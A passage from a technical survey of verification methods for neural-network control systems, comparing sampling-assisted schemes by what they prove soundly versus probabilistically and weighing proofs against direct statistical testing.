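The table compares the schemes. Every sound claim in it still refers to the analysed model.

| Scheme | Job of the samples | Sound part | Probabilistic part, and over what | If the samples are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-guided splitting | choose which cells to split | whole enclosure | none | slower or looser |
| Sampled slopes and candidate lines | propose bounds for activation functions | whole bound, after the check | none | slower or looser |
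| Sampled neuron intervals (PT-LiRPA) | replace proved intervals | propagation, if the intervals are right | the intervals, over random inputs | possible false "safe" |
| Falsification | find a violation | refutation, after a validated simulation | limit on the share of violations, over independent runs | missed violation |
| Branch and bound | supply counterexamples and upper bounds | whole verdict | none | slower |
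| Proved discrepancy function | provide the centre of each tube | whole verdict, if the simulation is validated | none | more simulations |
| Learned discrepancy function | estimate how fast runs separate | tube, if the function is valid | validity at most points, over pairs of runs and times | possible false "safe" |
| Padded hull of end states | outline the reachable set | containment, if the Lipschitz constant is valid and the samples are dense enough | sample density, over initial states | missed states |
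| Perception contract | fit a set of possible estimates | safety, if the set contains every estimate | share of estimates in the set, over single images | possible false "safe" |
| Conformal perception bound | measure errors over whole runs | reachable sets under the bound | whether a run respects the bound, over calibration and new runs | bound too small, or infinite |
| Interval Markov model | estimate how often each error occurs | model checking within the intervals | the intervals, over test images; the result is also a probability | wrong failure probability |
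| Surrogate with conformal residual | fit a model and measure its error | reachable sets of the surrogate | whether a run respects the residual bound, over calibration and new runs | large sets if the fit is poor; false "safe" if calibration is |
| Surrogate with proved error | fit a model | whole verdict | none | loose or rejected surrogate |
| Learned safe set with random tests | train and test the set | none | share of unsafe states, over random states in the set | smaller set or weaker certificate |

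The claims in rows with "none" in the fourth column have the full strength of a proof. In most of the other rows, poor samples can produce a false "safe" result because the proof uses an estimate as an input.

### Whether the strengths of both methods survive

A mixed claim can seem to be just a statistical claim with a computationally demanding proof added. The proof cannot raise the probability above 1 − α, and direct testing often gives a better figure, as it could for Ma and colleagues' policies. For Mountain Car, 1,500 safe runs would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.2 per cent, whereas Geng and colleagues took 256 hours to compute sets with a 95 per cent guarantee.

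Direct testing can never do worse on this measure. After a successful proof, every run that fails must have broken the error bound, so there are at most as many failures as runs that break it.

The proof also gives a guarantee that does not depend on how the initial states are distributed. In the running example, sound analysis shows that x never falls below −0.25 from any start in [0, 1], including the charging dock, as long as the perception error is at most 0.25. The remaining uncertainty is where and how often the error exceeds 0.25. An engineer can investigate this separately by testing the dock, the reflection and the worst lighting. From a record of 1,500 safe runs alone, she would not know which conditions to test and could infer little about a new distribution of starting points.

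The example also suggests reversing the two steps. An engineer can first prove how large an error the loop tolerates, then count how many fresh runs exceed it, instead of calibrating a 95 per cent bound and hoping that the proof succeeds. If none of 1,500 runs exceed it, at least 99.8 per cent of runs stay safe, with 95 per cent confidence. Direct testing gives the same figure, but here the engineer also has a proof that covers all runs with smaller errors. Hsieh and colleagues also work in this order, but with single images instead of whole runs.

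This only works if the error can be measured. Geng and colleagues could compare each estimate with the true position because they ran their tests in a simulator. On a road, an engineer needs a second, more accurate instrument and has to use it in the conditions that worry her. The tolerable error must also be larger than the actual errors, and near the safest states in Hsieh and colleagues' tests it often was not.
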